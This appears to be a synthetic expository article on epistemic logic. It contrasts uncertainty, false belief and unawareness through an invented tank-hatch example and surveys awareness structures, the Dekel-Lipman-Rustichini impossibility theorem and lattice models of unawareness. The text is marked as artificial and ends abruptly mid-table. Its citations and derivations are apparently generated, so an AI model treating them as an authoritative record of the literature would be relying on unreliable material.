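# False Belief, Unawareness and Unsafe Action: Logics for Agents That Miss Relevant Possibilities

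## Uncertainty, false belief and unawareness

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. A logician writes down what an agent (a person, a company, a computer program) knows and believes, and then proves what else must hold of that agent. Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951 started the modern subject, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the possible-worlds interpretation that most of it still relies on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). A second literature grew out of this one after 1988, when Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published the first formal treatment of awareness. According to Schipper's survey of that literature, *Awareness* (2014), computer scientists wanted logics for people and machines with limited reasoning ability, while economists had the narrower aim of modelling agents who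 process information without error but cannot conceive of everything.

Both literatures bear on unsafe action. An agent can do something dangerous because it believes something false or because a relevant possibility has never occurred to it. The act looks the same either way, but a warning that stops a mistaken agent may not stop one that is unaware of the possibility, so a model that distinguishes the two conditions is useful.

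### Four worlds and a hatch

A possible world (economists say "state") is a way things could be, complete at least with respect to the matters at hand. In an invented example, an agent must decide whether to open a hatch on a tank. Opening it is safe only if the tank is empty and a second feed line into the tank is closed. Let p stand for "the tank is empty" and q for "the second feed line is open". Each may be true or false, which gives four worlds.

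| World | Tank | Second feed line | Opening the hatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | empty (p) | open (q) | unsafe |
| w2 | empty (p) | closed (¬q) | safe |
| w3 | not empty (¬p) | open (q) | unsafe |
| w4 | not empty (¬p) | closed (¬q) | unsafe |

The latch works in all four worlds, so the agent can open the hatch in any of them. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, a paper on the logic of pilots' errors, distinguishes an action's precondition, the condition under which it is possible, from its safety precondition, the stricter condition under which it is safe. The safety precondition for opening the hatch is p ∧ ¬q ("p and not q"), which holds only at w2.

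The model represents the agent's view as a set of arrows between worlds, which logicians call an accessibility relation. An arrow from w4 to w2 means that if w4 is the actual world, the agent does not rule out w2. The agent believes a proposition at a given world when that proposition is true in every world the arrows from there reach. To believe p is therefore to have ruled out every world in which something is still in the tank. If the arrows reach some worlds where p is true and some where it is false, the agent believes neither p nor its negation.

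### The operators K and B

Logicians write Kφ for "the agent knows that φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes that φ", where φ stands for any proposition. Each operator has its own arrows, and knowledge and belief differ in which patterns of arrows the logician allows.

For knowledge, the axiom with the widest support is T, Kφ → φ: what an agent knows is true. In the diagram T amounts to a K-arrow from every world to itself, so that no agent can know itself out of the world it is actually in. Belief has no such axiom. The usual requirements on it are these:

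- D, ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ). The agent does not believe a contradiction. At least one B-arrow must leave every world.
- 4, Bφ → BBφ. If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. Wherever two B-arrows in succession lead, a single B-arrow leads too.
- 5, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. If the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not. When B-arrows lead from one world to two others, B-arrows also join those two.

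An agent that meets all of these conditions is consistent and is right about what it does and does not believe, but all its beliefs about the tank could still be false. Defining both operators by arrows also builds in an idealisation that no real person meets: an agent that believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ also believes ψ.

If an agent believes φ and φ is false, then φ is true in every world the agent considers possible but false in the actual world. The actual world is therefore not among those the agent considers possible. Even one minor false belief is enough to exclude it. It follows that an agent whose arrows reach the actual world has no false beliefs.

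Negative introspection for knowledge, the principle that an agent which does not know φ always knows that it does not, fits poorly with error. Many computer scientists and economists assume this principle, and it may seem natural to grant knowledge the same self-inspection as belief. But a conflict arises for an agent that believes it knows φ but does not, once negative introspection is added to the three principles Ahrenbach uses to link knowledge and belief: an agent believes whatever it knows, knows what it believes, and believes that it knows whatever it believes.

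1. By negative introspection, the agent knows that it does not know φ.
2. Since it believes whatever it knows, it believes that it does not know φ.
3. It also believes that it does know φ, which gives it contradictory beliefs, and D forbids that.

An agent that believes it knows φ therefore does know φ. Since an agent also believes that it knows everything it believes, all its beliefs are knowledge and, by T, true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kraus and Lehmann stated this collapse in 1986. Giving up any one of the four principles that produce it (negative introspection for knowledge, D for belief, and the first and third of the links) prevents it. Ahrenbach gives up negative introspection for knowledge, which is the sensible choice for a logic of accidents because the logic has to describe a pilot who wrongly believes he knows something.

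### Three agents at the hatch

Three agents now stand at the hatch. For each of them, opening it would be unsafe.

| | Unsure agent | Mistaken agent | Unaware agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | w4 | w4 | w1 |
| Worlds it does not rule out | w2, w4 | w2 | w1, w2 |
| The tank | cannot tell whether p | believes p, wrongly | believes p, rightly |
| The second line | believes ¬q, rightly | believes ¬q, rightly | has no conception of q |
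| What would help | evidence | correction | a new concept |

Most decision theory deals with agents like the unsure agent. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes uncertainty as being able to conceive of a proposition without knowing whether it holds, which fits this agent. It considers the dangerous world w4 possible, so if it is cautious, it already has a reason to leave the hatch shut.

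The mistaken agent stands in front of the same tank, perhaps with a gauge stuck at zero. Its only B-arrow leads to w2, the one world where opening is safe. It does not know p, since p is false and T applies. Nor does it know that it lacks this knowledge. From w4 its K-arrows lead to w4 and to w2, and at w2 the only K-arrow leads back to w2, so that at w2 the agent would know p. Its knowledge therefore leaves open a world in which it does know that the tank is empty. (Some economists define unawareness by exactly this double lack of knowledge, a definition that others dispute.)

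The unaware agent is right about the tank but has never conceived of a second feed line. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, defines unawareness of a proposition as lacking the basic representational resources needed to entertain it. His example is a man from a tribe that has had no outside contact for centuries, and a proposition about how far north the eastern grey kangaroo lives. The man neither believes nor doubts the proposition. He has not suspended judgement either, because a person suspends judgement after considering a question, and he may not know that there is a question. The unaware agent at the hatch is in the same position with respect to q.

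The table does not show how hard it is to distinguish unawareness from uncertainty. An engineer who knows about the second line but cannot tell whether it is open would have the same arrows to w1 and w2 as an agent with no concept of the line. Elliott uses a four-world example of the same shape to show an odd consequence. If p is true in every world the agent considers, then so is "p or q", and by the rule for B the agent believes that the tank is empty or the second line is open. An agent with no concept of the line can hardly believe that, so explicit belief, meaning belief the agent can actually entertain, requires more than arrows. The problem begins when the modeller fixes a list of atomic propositions, here p and q. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, standard epistemic logic assumes that this list exhausts the space of propositions for the agent. Arrows can then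 record which worlds the agent has ruled out, but not that it never had the means to tell w1 from w2.

The unaware agent may still have a false belief. It has none that can be stated in terms of p and q, since the actual world w1 is among those it considers. But if it opens the hatch, it presumably thinks that doing so is safe, because in its poorer vocabulary an empty tank is all that safety requires. Holliday has a parallel case from finance. An investor who has the concept of profitability falsely believes that a firm is profitable, partly because he has never conceived of the sophisticated kind of fraud the firm is committing. So unawareness of one proposition can produce a false belief about another, and whether an agent is mistaken or unaware depends on which proposition is at issue.

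### Why unawareness is not probability zero

An agent that is unaware of q assigns it no probability at all. In the framework of Schipper's (2012) *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, the probability of an event outside the agent's vocabulary is undefined. A referee quoted in that paper described a different view, that the unaware agent gives q a probability of zero, as a "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature. This view is natural, but it conflicts with the symmetry of awareness, since an agent can think that the line is open if and only if it can think that it is closed. The probabilities of q and ¬q add up to one, so an agent that gives q zero is certain that the line is closed. At w1 that belief is false, which makes this another mistaken agent rather than an unaware one.

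Schipper also shows how the difference could appear in behaviour. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer is responsible for the lawsuit under contract 1, and the seller is responsible under contract 2. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens. A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 may be assigning probability zero to a lawsuit. A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 may be assigning probability zero to no lawsuit. These probabilities cannot both be zero, so indifference among all three contracts is consistent with unawareness but not with any assignment of probabilities.

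The test distinguishes unawareness from probability zero, as Schipper intends, but it does not show whether an agent lacks a concept or has only overlooked a clause. His buyer misses clauses in a long legal document, and a buyer who knows what a lawsuit is but skimmed that page would be just as indifferent among the three.

### Why it is not inattention

That buyer is inattentive, and ordinary English does not clearly distinguish inattention from unawareness. Nor does it clearly distinguish awareness from knowledge. In Schipper's example, "I was aware of the red traffic light" means that the driver knew about it. The technical literature has sometimes used "awareness" loosely too. Elliott finds four notions of it in Fagin and Halpern's founding paper: being able to entertain a possibility, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within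 a given time. He adopts the first and argues that it is the weakest, since nobody can attend to a possibility, consider it or derive it without being able to entertain it.

An inattentive agent at the hatch might be an operator who could draw the pipework from memory but is in a hurry and doesn't look at the second valve. She has the concept of the valve but fails to use it, so a checklist would be enough to remind her.

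The boundary is less clear than this pair of cases suggests. On Elliott's definition, an agent is aware of a proposition if it has the concepts needed to form it, whether or not it ever does. An agent that understands "feed line", "second" and "open" therefore counts as aware of q, even if it has never thought of a second line. Economists often describe awareness as being "present to mind", which sounds much more like attention, but they also describe unawareness as "lack of conception", which does not. "It never occurred to me" can mean either that the speaker lacked the concepts or that they had them but never had the thought. We can settle the matter for the invented agent by stipulating that its vocabulary has words for the tank, the hatch and the gauge, but none for anything that feeds the tank. With a real operator or machine, it may take some work to find out which condition applies.

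### Evidence, correction and concepts

The unsure agent needs evidence. If it looks at a working gauge, it can rule out w2, which leaves w4, and it then knows to keep the hatch shut. In the simplest models, learning only removes worlds and never adds them.

Learning of that kind cannot correct the mistaken agent's belief. The agent considers only w2, so eliminating every world where the tank is empty would leave it with no worlds, which D rules out. Something has to make it give up a belief and readmit w4, which it had excluded. A good reading from a second gauge may do this, but only if the agent trusts that gauge over its existing beliefs.

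More evidence about the tank, however reliable, would not help the unaware agent, which is already right about the tank. The agent lacks q, which a person can supply without asserting anything, by asking "Is the second feed line open?" This question adds nothing for the unsure agent or the mistaken one, both of which already believe that the line is closed. But if the person also explains what a feed line is, the question turns the unaware agent's unawareness into uncertainty. The agent still considers w1 and w2, but can now tell them apart and check the valve. The false assurance "The second feed line is closed" would also give the agent the concept, along with a false belief if the agent trusted the speaker.

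## Awareness as a set of sentences

In a model with only arrows, the unaware agent at the hatch counts as believing that the tank is empty or the second line is open. To fix this, Fagin and Halpern (1985) required an agent to be aware of something before it could have beliefs about it, and they represented awareness by giving each world a set of sentences. Their paper, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, was a preliminary report on work they published in full in 1988.

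### Logical omniscience

The unwanted belief in "p or q" is one symptom of a wider problem, which logicians call logical omniscience. An agent whose beliefs are defined by arrows believes every consequence of them, including theorems that nobody has proved. Gogoladze (2016), in *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents*, separates several properties that go under this name. Applied to belief, they include the following:

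- Logical truths. The agent believes all of them, for example "the second line is open or it is not".
- Entailment. If φ entails ψ, an agent that believes φ believes ψ. This is how p leads to "p or q".
- Equivalence. The agent believes both of two logically equivalent sentences or neither. An agent that believes p also believes (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q).
- Conjunction. An agent that believes φ and believes ψ believes φ ∧ ψ.
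- Believed implication. An agent that believes φ and believes φ → ψ believes ψ.

Real agents fall short of this ideal for different reasons. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, mentions an adversary in a security problem who cannot factor a large number. The adversary understands the question and lacks only computing power, whereas the unaware agent at the hatch could have unlimited computing power and still never arrive at q. The 1985 report offers three logics for such agents. One extends Hector Levesque's logic of implicit and explicit belief to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. Another treats each agent as a society of minds whose clusters of belief may contradict one another. Later work on unawareness took up the remaining one, the awareness logic.

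### A list at every world

The language starts from atomic propositions such as p and q and builds longer sentences with "not", "and" and three operators. B is the belief operator of the hatch example, which now stands for implicit belief. A stands for awareness and X for explicit belief. An awareness structure has worlds, arrows and an assignment of truth values to the atomic propositions at each world, as before. It also has a function 𝒜 that gives each world w a set of sentences 𝒜(w), the agent's awareness set at w. The truth conditions for the three operators are:

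- Bφ is true at w when φ is true at every world that an arrow from w reaches.
- Aφ is true at w when φ is in 𝒜(w).
- Xφ is true at w when Bφ and Aφ are both true at w.

So Xφ is equivalent to Bφ ∧ Aφ. The same definitions work for knowledge, with K-arrows in place of B-arrows.

The definition so far allows an awareness set to contain any sentences, as *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, a later paper on this logic, notes. All five properties can therefore fail for explicit belief. For example, if 𝒜(w) contains φ and φ → ψ but not ψ, the agent can explicitly believe the first two without explicitly believing ψ. The set may even contain φ ∧ ψ without ψ ∧ φ. Schipper suggests that this could help model online search, where people usually stop at the first satisfactory result, so what they become aware of depends on the order of the list.

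### Two restrictions

To model an agent that lacks concepts, most authors impose two restrictions on the awareness sets. One is that awareness is generated by primitive propositions: φ is in 𝒜(w) exactly when every atomic proposition that occurs in φ is in 𝒜(w). The modeller then only has to choose a vocabulary. Several principles become valid:

- Aφ ↔ A¬φ. This is the symmetry of awareness again.
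- A(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (Aφ ∧ Aψ). Awareness of a conjunction is awareness of both parts.
- Aφ ↔ ABφ and Aφ ↔ AAφ. An agent that can think about the line can also think about its own beliefs about the line and its own awareness of it.

This restriction brings back part of logical omniscience. Suppose the agent explicitly believes φ and φ → ψ. Then it implicitly believes ψ, by the rule for B. Since it is aware of φ → ψ, it is aware of every atomic proposition in ψ, and so of ψ. It therefore believes ψ explicitly. Explicit belief is closed under conjunction for a similar reason. The other three properties fail only where a sentence brings in an atomic proposition from outside the agent's vocabulary, so the agent reasons perfectly within its vocabulary.

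That is a strong idealisation. Schipper asks whether someone who can think about each of many propositions can also think about all of them joined in one very complicated sentence, since failing to connect one's thoughts also looks like a kind of unawareness. Elliott accepts that, on his definition, a person may be aware of a proposition so long that no human brain has enough neurons to entertain it. This is reasonable if awareness means having the concepts, but it makes the logic a poor guide to what an agent will actually think of.

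The other restriction is that agents know what they are aware of. If an arrow leads from one world to another, the agent has the same awareness set at both. Two further principles become valid, Aφ → BAφ and ¬Aφ → B¬Aφ. According to the second of these, an agent that is unaware of q implicitly believes that it is unaware of q. It cannot believe this explicitly, because the sentence ¬Aq contains q. (An agent might still suspect that there is something it has no concept of, but to express that suspicion the language would need quantifiers.)

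Schipper illustrates both restrictions with the owner of a firm and a possible buyer. Only the owner is aware of a lawsuit that would lower the value of each $100 share by $20, and only the buyer is aware of an innovation that would raise it by $20. The owner's awareness set contains every sentence built from the proposition about the lawsuit alone, including the sentence that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, which the owner knows explicitly. The owner also implicitly knows that he is unaware of the innovation, and Schipper finds this implicit knowledge hard to interpret.

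Halpern proved in 2001 that a short list of axioms yields every valid sentence about knowledge and awareness when both restrictions hold and the K-arrows divide the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Negative introspection then holds only in a weakened form, (¬Kφ ∧ Aφ) → K¬Kφ. If an agent is aware of φ but does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ.

### Back to the hatch

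The unaware agent is at w1. Its awareness set is the same at every world and contains exactly the sentences built from p. In the original example, the agent's arrows lead to w1 and w2. A modeller could instead draw a single arrow to w2 to represent an agent that behaves as if nothing else could be wrong. The table compares the two versions.

| Sentence | Implicit belief, arrows to w1 and w2 | Implicit belief, arrow to w2 only | Aware | Explicit belief |
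|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (the tank is empty) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p ∨ q | yes | yes | no | no |
| q ∨ ¬q | yes | yes | no | no |
| ¬q (the second line is closed) | no | yes | no | no |

The definition removes the belief in "p or q" that caused the trouble. With the single arrow to w2, the agent still implicitly believes that the second line is closed (¬q), which is false at w1, but it cannot believe this explicitly because q is not in its vocabulary. All its explicit beliefs are therefore true. A mistaken agent with the same arrow and a vocabulary that includes q would believe ¬q explicitly. Awareness structures can therefore distinguish false belief from unawareness even when the arrows are identical.

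The two versions give the agent the same explicit beliefs as long as its vocabulary contains only p. The explicit beliefs differ if the vocabulary also contains "safe", an atomic proposition s that is true only at w2. With the single arrow, the agent explicitly but wrongly believes that opening the hatch is safe. With arrows to both worlds, it has no explicit belief about whether opening the hatch is safe, which does not fit an agent that opens it. The implicit belief in ¬q thus represents something the agent takes for granted but cannot formulate. A modeller who prefers to keep both arrows can instead let "safe" mean only "the tank is empty", as in the original example.

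### Can the list be anything?

An obvious complaint about the unrestricted logic is that it explains nothing, since a modeller can produce any pattern of belief by writing a suitable list. Halpern and Pucella state a theorem that makes this exact. For any finite set F of sentences and any consistent set G of sentences, some awareness structure has a world where everything in G is true and the agent explicitly believes the sentences in F and no others. The proof needs only one world and no arrows. Without arrows, the agent implicitly believes everything, because there is no world where a sentence could fail. The agent's explicit beliefs are then exactly the sentences in its awareness set, which can be chosen to equal F. The resulting logic has the axioms of the ordinary logic of "not" and "and", and none about belief.

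Axiom D requires at least one arrow from every world, which ensures that the agent's explicit beliefs are jointly consistent. If every world also has an arrow to itself, the beliefs must be true. But the agent may still explicitly believe "the tank is empty and the gauge works" without explicitly believing that the tank is empty.

The usual reply is that the modeller must first decide what awareness means in the application, and this decision restricts the list. Halpern and Pucella point out that rival approaches face the same problem. A modeller who lists the agent's beliefs directly must explain where that list comes from, and one who lets the agent consider logically impossible worlds must specify which ones. Halpern and Pucella think primitive-generated awareness handles the problem well for an agent that lacks concepts, because building the model is then no harder than building one with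 arrows alone.

Awareness sets also have other uses. For example, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but does not know what algorithm Eve uses. Alice can consider some worlds where Eve is aware of the message and others where she is not. Eve understands what a decrypted message is in either case, so a new concept would not help her. An A in a formula therefore does not by itself show that an agent lacks a concept. A reader has to know how the modeller chose the sentences in the awareness set before deciding what would prevent the agent's next mistake.

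Another response is to start from the explicit beliefs themselves, though a bare list of beliefs needs as much explanation as a bare list of things the agent is aware of. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) represents an agent by a belief base, the set of sentences it explicitly believes, and shows that the resulting logic can be translated efficiently into the logic of general awareness. Gogoladze also begins with a finite list of believed sentences, which must not include an outright contradiction. She found that when the agent notices a conflict among its beliefs, it has no reason to drop one rather than another, because they all have the same standing. It may then repeatedly give up a belief and add it again. She therefore replaced the list of beliefs with a list of pieces of evidence, from which the agent computes its beliefs.

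In Elliott's model, an agent is aware of propositions rather than sentences. He identifies propositions with sets of worlds and requires the collection an agent is aware of to be closed under "not" and "and", so it can no longer be an arbitrary list. For the unaware agent at the hatch, the collection contains just four propositions: the tank is empty {w1, w2}, the tank is not empty {w3, w4}, the set of all worlds, and the empty set. It excludes both "the second line is open", {w1, w3}, and "p or q", {w1, w2, w3}. The drawback is that "the second line is open or it is not" and "the tank is empty or it is not" both pick out the set of all worlds, so the agent believes both or neither, whereas Fagin and Halpern's sentences can distinguish them.

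### Believing what one cannot conceive

Schipper raises a more philosophical objection to implicit belief. He compares implicit knowledge of something the agent cannot conceive of to Isaac Newton announcing that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Some authors reply that implicit knowledge is what the agent would know if it were aware. Schipper thinks this reply fails because becoming aware changes an agent's state of mind, and the agent might no longer know what it implicitly knew before.

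*Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2023) presents the dispute as a dinner conversation between an economist and a computer scientist. The economist complains that nobody can test for implicit knowledge, because asking an agent about a proposition makes the agent aware of it, and the answer then reveals only explicit knowledge. The computer scientist replies that an engineer who designs a distributed system may know what information the system holds before the system uses it. He adds that varying awareness while holding implicit knowledge fixed would isolate the effect of awareness on behaviour. The economist likes the idea but notes that an awareness structure need not contain the second state this comparison requires.

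The underlying question in the dispute is whether the model is the agent's own or an outside observer's. An awareness structure describes the agent from outside, and an unaware agent who saw the four-world diagram would learn about the second line. Belardinelli and Schipper construct a family of smaller models, one for each vocabulary, each agreeing with the original on every sentence in its vocabulary. They also define implicit knowledge within the economists' event-based models, which start from explicit knowledge, and prove the two approaches equivalent. This shows that implicit knowledge is a coherent notion, but does not answer the economist's question about testing.

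Elliott defends part of the notion of implicit belief by dividing it in two. Broad implicit belief covers everything that the agent's explicit beliefs entail, and narrow implicit belief covers only the consequences that the agent has the concepts to entertain. He imagines two people whose mental maps of Australia look the same, except that only the first map's key has a symbol for kangaroos. The absence of the symbol on the first map means that there are no kangaroos, while on the second it means nothing. Both maps entail "Sydney is on the southeast coast or there are kangaroos in the far north", but the second person could never use this in reasoning. Elliott thinks people can be criticised as irrational for failing to act on a narrow implicit belief, but not for failing to act on information like this.

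Under Elliott's distinction, the agent at the hatch implicitly believes "The tank is empty or the second line is open" in the broad sense, because it follows from the agent's explicit belief p. ¬q does not follow from p. If p is all the agent explicitly believes, it has no implicit belief in ¬q on Elliott's account, even in the broad sense, whereas Fagin and Halpern's account allows a modeller to create one by erasing an arrow. Implicit belief in ¬q would have better support if the agent explicitly believed "nothing can get into the tank", which requires no concept of a feed line. That belief rules out every world where the second line is open, but it is false at w1, so the agent would be mistaken as well as unaware.

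### When awareness and implicit knowledge are not enough

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) criticizes the definition of explicit knowledge itself, using the example of two students in a geometry exam that asks whether an angle x is 30 degrees. The solution uses three facts, one of which is that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles. Both students know all three facts implicitly, but one is unaware of the exterior-angle rule, so she misses an intermediate step and cannot answer. Under Fagin and Halpern's definition she still explicitly knows the answer, because her implicit knowledge is closed under implication and so includes it, and she is aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees", which the question contains.

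Kubono and Tojo repair the definition by adding a second relation between worlds. Two worlds are awareness-indistinguishable for an agent if it has the same awareness set at both and they agree on every atomic proposition in that set. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if the sentence is true at every world the agent can reach by combining this relation with the ordinary K-arrows. In the exam, the second student cannot distinguish the actual world from one where the intermediate step is false. An ordinary arrow leads from that other world to one where the angle is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer. The first student is aware of the intermediate step and can tell the worlds apart. Explicit knowledge still requires both awareness and implicit knowledge, but together they are no longer sufficient.

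Their examples also make implicit knowledge easier to understand. A woman reading a cookbook implicitly knows the colour of her phone, and she will know it explicitly as soon as someone asks. Kubono and Tojo do not credit anyone with implicit knowledge that a stranger is their cousin if they have never heard of the relationship. This answers the Newton objection for knowledge the agent has but is not attending to, a case closer to inattention than to a missing concept. It does not support the idea that the agent at the hatch knows anything about a line it cannot conceive of.

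The repair is based on the view that an agent explicitly knows a conclusion only if it is aware of every premise the conclusion depends on. This is plausible for knowledge but would be too strict for belief, because the agent that opens the hatch believes that opening it is safe, even though it is safe only if a line the agent has never thought of is closed.

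## Why ordinary state spaces leave no room for unawareness

Fagin and Halpern's logic records an agent's awareness as a list of sentences at each world. Economists usually represent a fact by an event rather than a sentence. An event is the set of states (their word for worlds) in which the fact holds, so "the second line is open" is the set {w1, w3}. A model of unawareness that uses events would be useful to them because unforeseen contingencies may explain why people don't write the contracts that economic theory predicts. But Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that the usual kind of state space cannot provide one.

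In the usual model, P(ω) is the set of states that the arrows from ω reach, and the agent knows an event E at ω if P(ω) lies inside E. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows E, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. Since K(E) is also an event, the modeller can form ¬K(E), K¬K(E) and so on without a formal language.

### Watson and the silent night

Before 1998, several economists hoped to model unawareness by giving up negative introspection. The idea is natural enough. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who contracts to have a house built and does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know. (The economist Oliver Hart had failed to foresee this when planning his own home.)

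Their main example, adapted from John Geanakoplos, has three states. In state a, a human intruder enters and the dog barks. In state b, a dog intrudes and the cat howls. In state c, there is no intruder and the night is silent. Sherlock Holmes infers c from the silence, but Dr Watson infers nothing from it, so his possibility sets are P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

Watson knows {a} only at a, so he doesn't know it at b or c. The only state where he knows that he doesn't know it is b, because at c he still considers a possible. So at c he doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The same holds at every further level, and it looks as if the possibility has never occurred to him.

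The problem is Watson's awareness of his own unawareness. Suppose being unaware of an event means not knowing it, not knowing that one doesn't know it, and so on. Watson is unaware of {a} only at c, so "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is the event {c}. He doesn't know {c} at any state, so at every state he knows that he doesn't know it. This knowledge makes him aware of {c}. At c, then, Watson is unaware of the intruder but aware of being unaware of the intruder. A person may suspect that something has escaped him, but he can hardly have in mind exactly what it is.

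### Three axioms and a short proof

Dekel and colleagues do not define unawareness. They allow any operator U, where U(E) is the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E, provided that it satisfies three axioms:

- Plausibility, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection, KU(E) = ∅. At no state does the agent know that it is unaware of E.
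- AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ UU(E). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had earlier defined unawareness as the double lack of knowledge that plausibility describes. Dekel and colleagues treat this lack only as a necessary condition, because an agent may lack knowledge at two levels and regain it at the next. At c, Watson does not know that someone has intruded, and he does not know that he doesn't know it. At the third level, though, he does know that he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.

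Plausibility fits only one sense of "unaware". A doctor fifty years before the paper was unaware of AIDS in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the question would have made her aware of the possibility.

KU introspection concerns specific events, so an agent can still suspect in general that she is unaware of something. Walker (2011) calls this conscious unawareness in *Unawareness with “Possible” Possible Worlds*. In one of his examples, Martha, an inexperienced card player, correctly works out that her hand is unbeatable under the rules she knows, but she declines to bet because there may be rules she has never heard of. The axiom prevents her only from knowing which rule she is missing.

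The proof needs one more condition, on knowledge. Let Ω be the set of all states, the trivial event that holds whatever happens. Necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, requires that the agent always know Ω. Arrows guarantee this, since they cannot lead outside the state space. Now suppose that the agent is unaware of some event E at some state.

1. By AU introspection, the agent is unaware of U(E) at that state.
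2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), it does not know that it does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, it knows U(E) at no state. "The agent does not know U(E)" therefore holds at every state, which makes it the event Ω.
4. So the agent does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation.

In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅. The agent is never unaware of anything.

At the hatch, let E be {w1, w3}, the event that the second line is open, and suppose that the agent is unaware of E at w1. By step 4, it does not know {w1, w2, w3, w4}. But "the tank is empty or it is not" is the same set of four worlds, so the agent does not know that either. In this model, the agent can be unaware of the second line only if it also fails to know a trivial truth about the tank, which it fully understands.

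Another version of the theorem replaces necessitation with monotonicity, the condition that K(E) ⊆ K(F) whenever E ⊆ F. Steps 1 to 3 still show that an agent unaware of even one event does not know Ω. Every event F is a subset of Ω, so an agent that knew F would also know Ω. An agent unaware of even one event at a state therefore knows nothing at that state.

Neither version requires that what the agent knows be true, and Schipper points out that other notions of belief have the same difficulty. For example, an agent that believes whatever it assigns a probability of at least 0.9 always believes Ω, so replacing arrows with probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty.

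### Which premise is at fault?

AU introspection is the axiom that conflicts most directly with arrows. In Watson's model, the other two axioms hold and he is still unaware of something. But without AU introspection, an agent could contemplate its own unawareness of the feed line while having no idea of the line, which is the absurdity the axiom was meant to exclude. Holliday weakens one of the axioms in his partial-state model. Most of the models Schipper surveys change the state space instead.

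A modeller could also give up both necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example that does so, satisfies all three axioms and contains some unawareness. At state c, the agent knows {a, c} but does not know {a, b, c}, although the second event only adds a possibility. They rule out such models with a further condition, weak necessitation, which says that an agent that is aware of a proposition knows the obvious tautologies about it, such as "if the tank is empty, it is empty". This is hard to deny, because it concerns only propositions that the agent can think about. On events the condition becomes ¬U(F) ⊆ K(Ω), so an agent that does not know Ω is unaware of every F. Since unawareness of any E already implies not knowing Ω, an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

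To find out what was causing the conflict, Dekel and colleagues went back from events to the propositions behind them. They identified two assumptions that every ordinary state space builds in:

- Real states. At each state every proposition is either true or false, and the obvious tautologies are true.
- Event sufficiency. If two propositions are true at exactly the same states, the agent knows one wherever it knows the other and is aware of one wherever it is aware of the other.

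In the hatch example, "the tank is empty or it is not" is true in all four worlds. By KU introspection, so is "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the second line". An unaware agent should know the first sentence and be unable to form the second. But given real states, both sentences correspond to the same event, so under event sufficiency the model must treat them alike. Fagin and Halpern's logic avoids the theorem by giving up event sufficiency, since an awareness set can contain one sentence and leave out the other.

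Dekel and colleagues thought it at least as natural to give up real states. In the usual model, a state is both the analyst's and the agent's description of how things might be. If the agent has no conception of the second line, the states it has in mind should leave the line out, so that "the second line is open" is neither true nor false in them. Their appendix contains a small model of this kind, based loosely on work by Modica and Rustichini. It has one real state and one subjective state, which is the real state as the agent sees it. Each proposition corresponds to two sets of states, one where it is true and one where it is false, and the agent is unaware of the proposition if the subjective state is in neither set. All three axioms then hold, together with versions of necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues offered this model only to show the limits of their theorem and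 did not claim it was a useful model of unawareness.

### A poorer state space for the hatch

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) developed the idea into a general model for several agents. The model has separate state spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. These spaces form a complete lattice, so any group of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The hatch example needs only two spaces. The rich space contains w1, w2, w3 and w4. The poor space contains v1 and v2, which describe only the tank. The tank is empty in v1 and not empty in v2.

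A projection maps each rich state to the poor state that describes it without the second line. Here it maps w1 and w2 to v1, and w3 and w4 to v2. Every poor state must be the projection of some rich state. In a model with more than two spaces, projecting to a poorer space in two steps must give the same state as projecting to it directly.

To construct an event, the modeller chooses a space, marks some of its states and adds every state in a richer space that projects to a marked one. The chosen space is the event's base space and represents the smallest vocabulary that can express the fact. "The tank is empty" has the poor space as its base, so the modeller marks v1 and adds w1 and w2. "The second line is open" has the rich space as its base and consists of w1 and w3. Some sets of states, such as {v1, w1}, are not events.

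The negation of an event consists of the states in its base space that are not in the event, together with the richer states that project to them. States in poorer spaces belong to neither the event nor its negation, so the negation is no longer the event's full complement.

| Fact | Holds at | Fails at | Undefined at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is empty | w1, w2, v1 | w3, w4, v2 | none |
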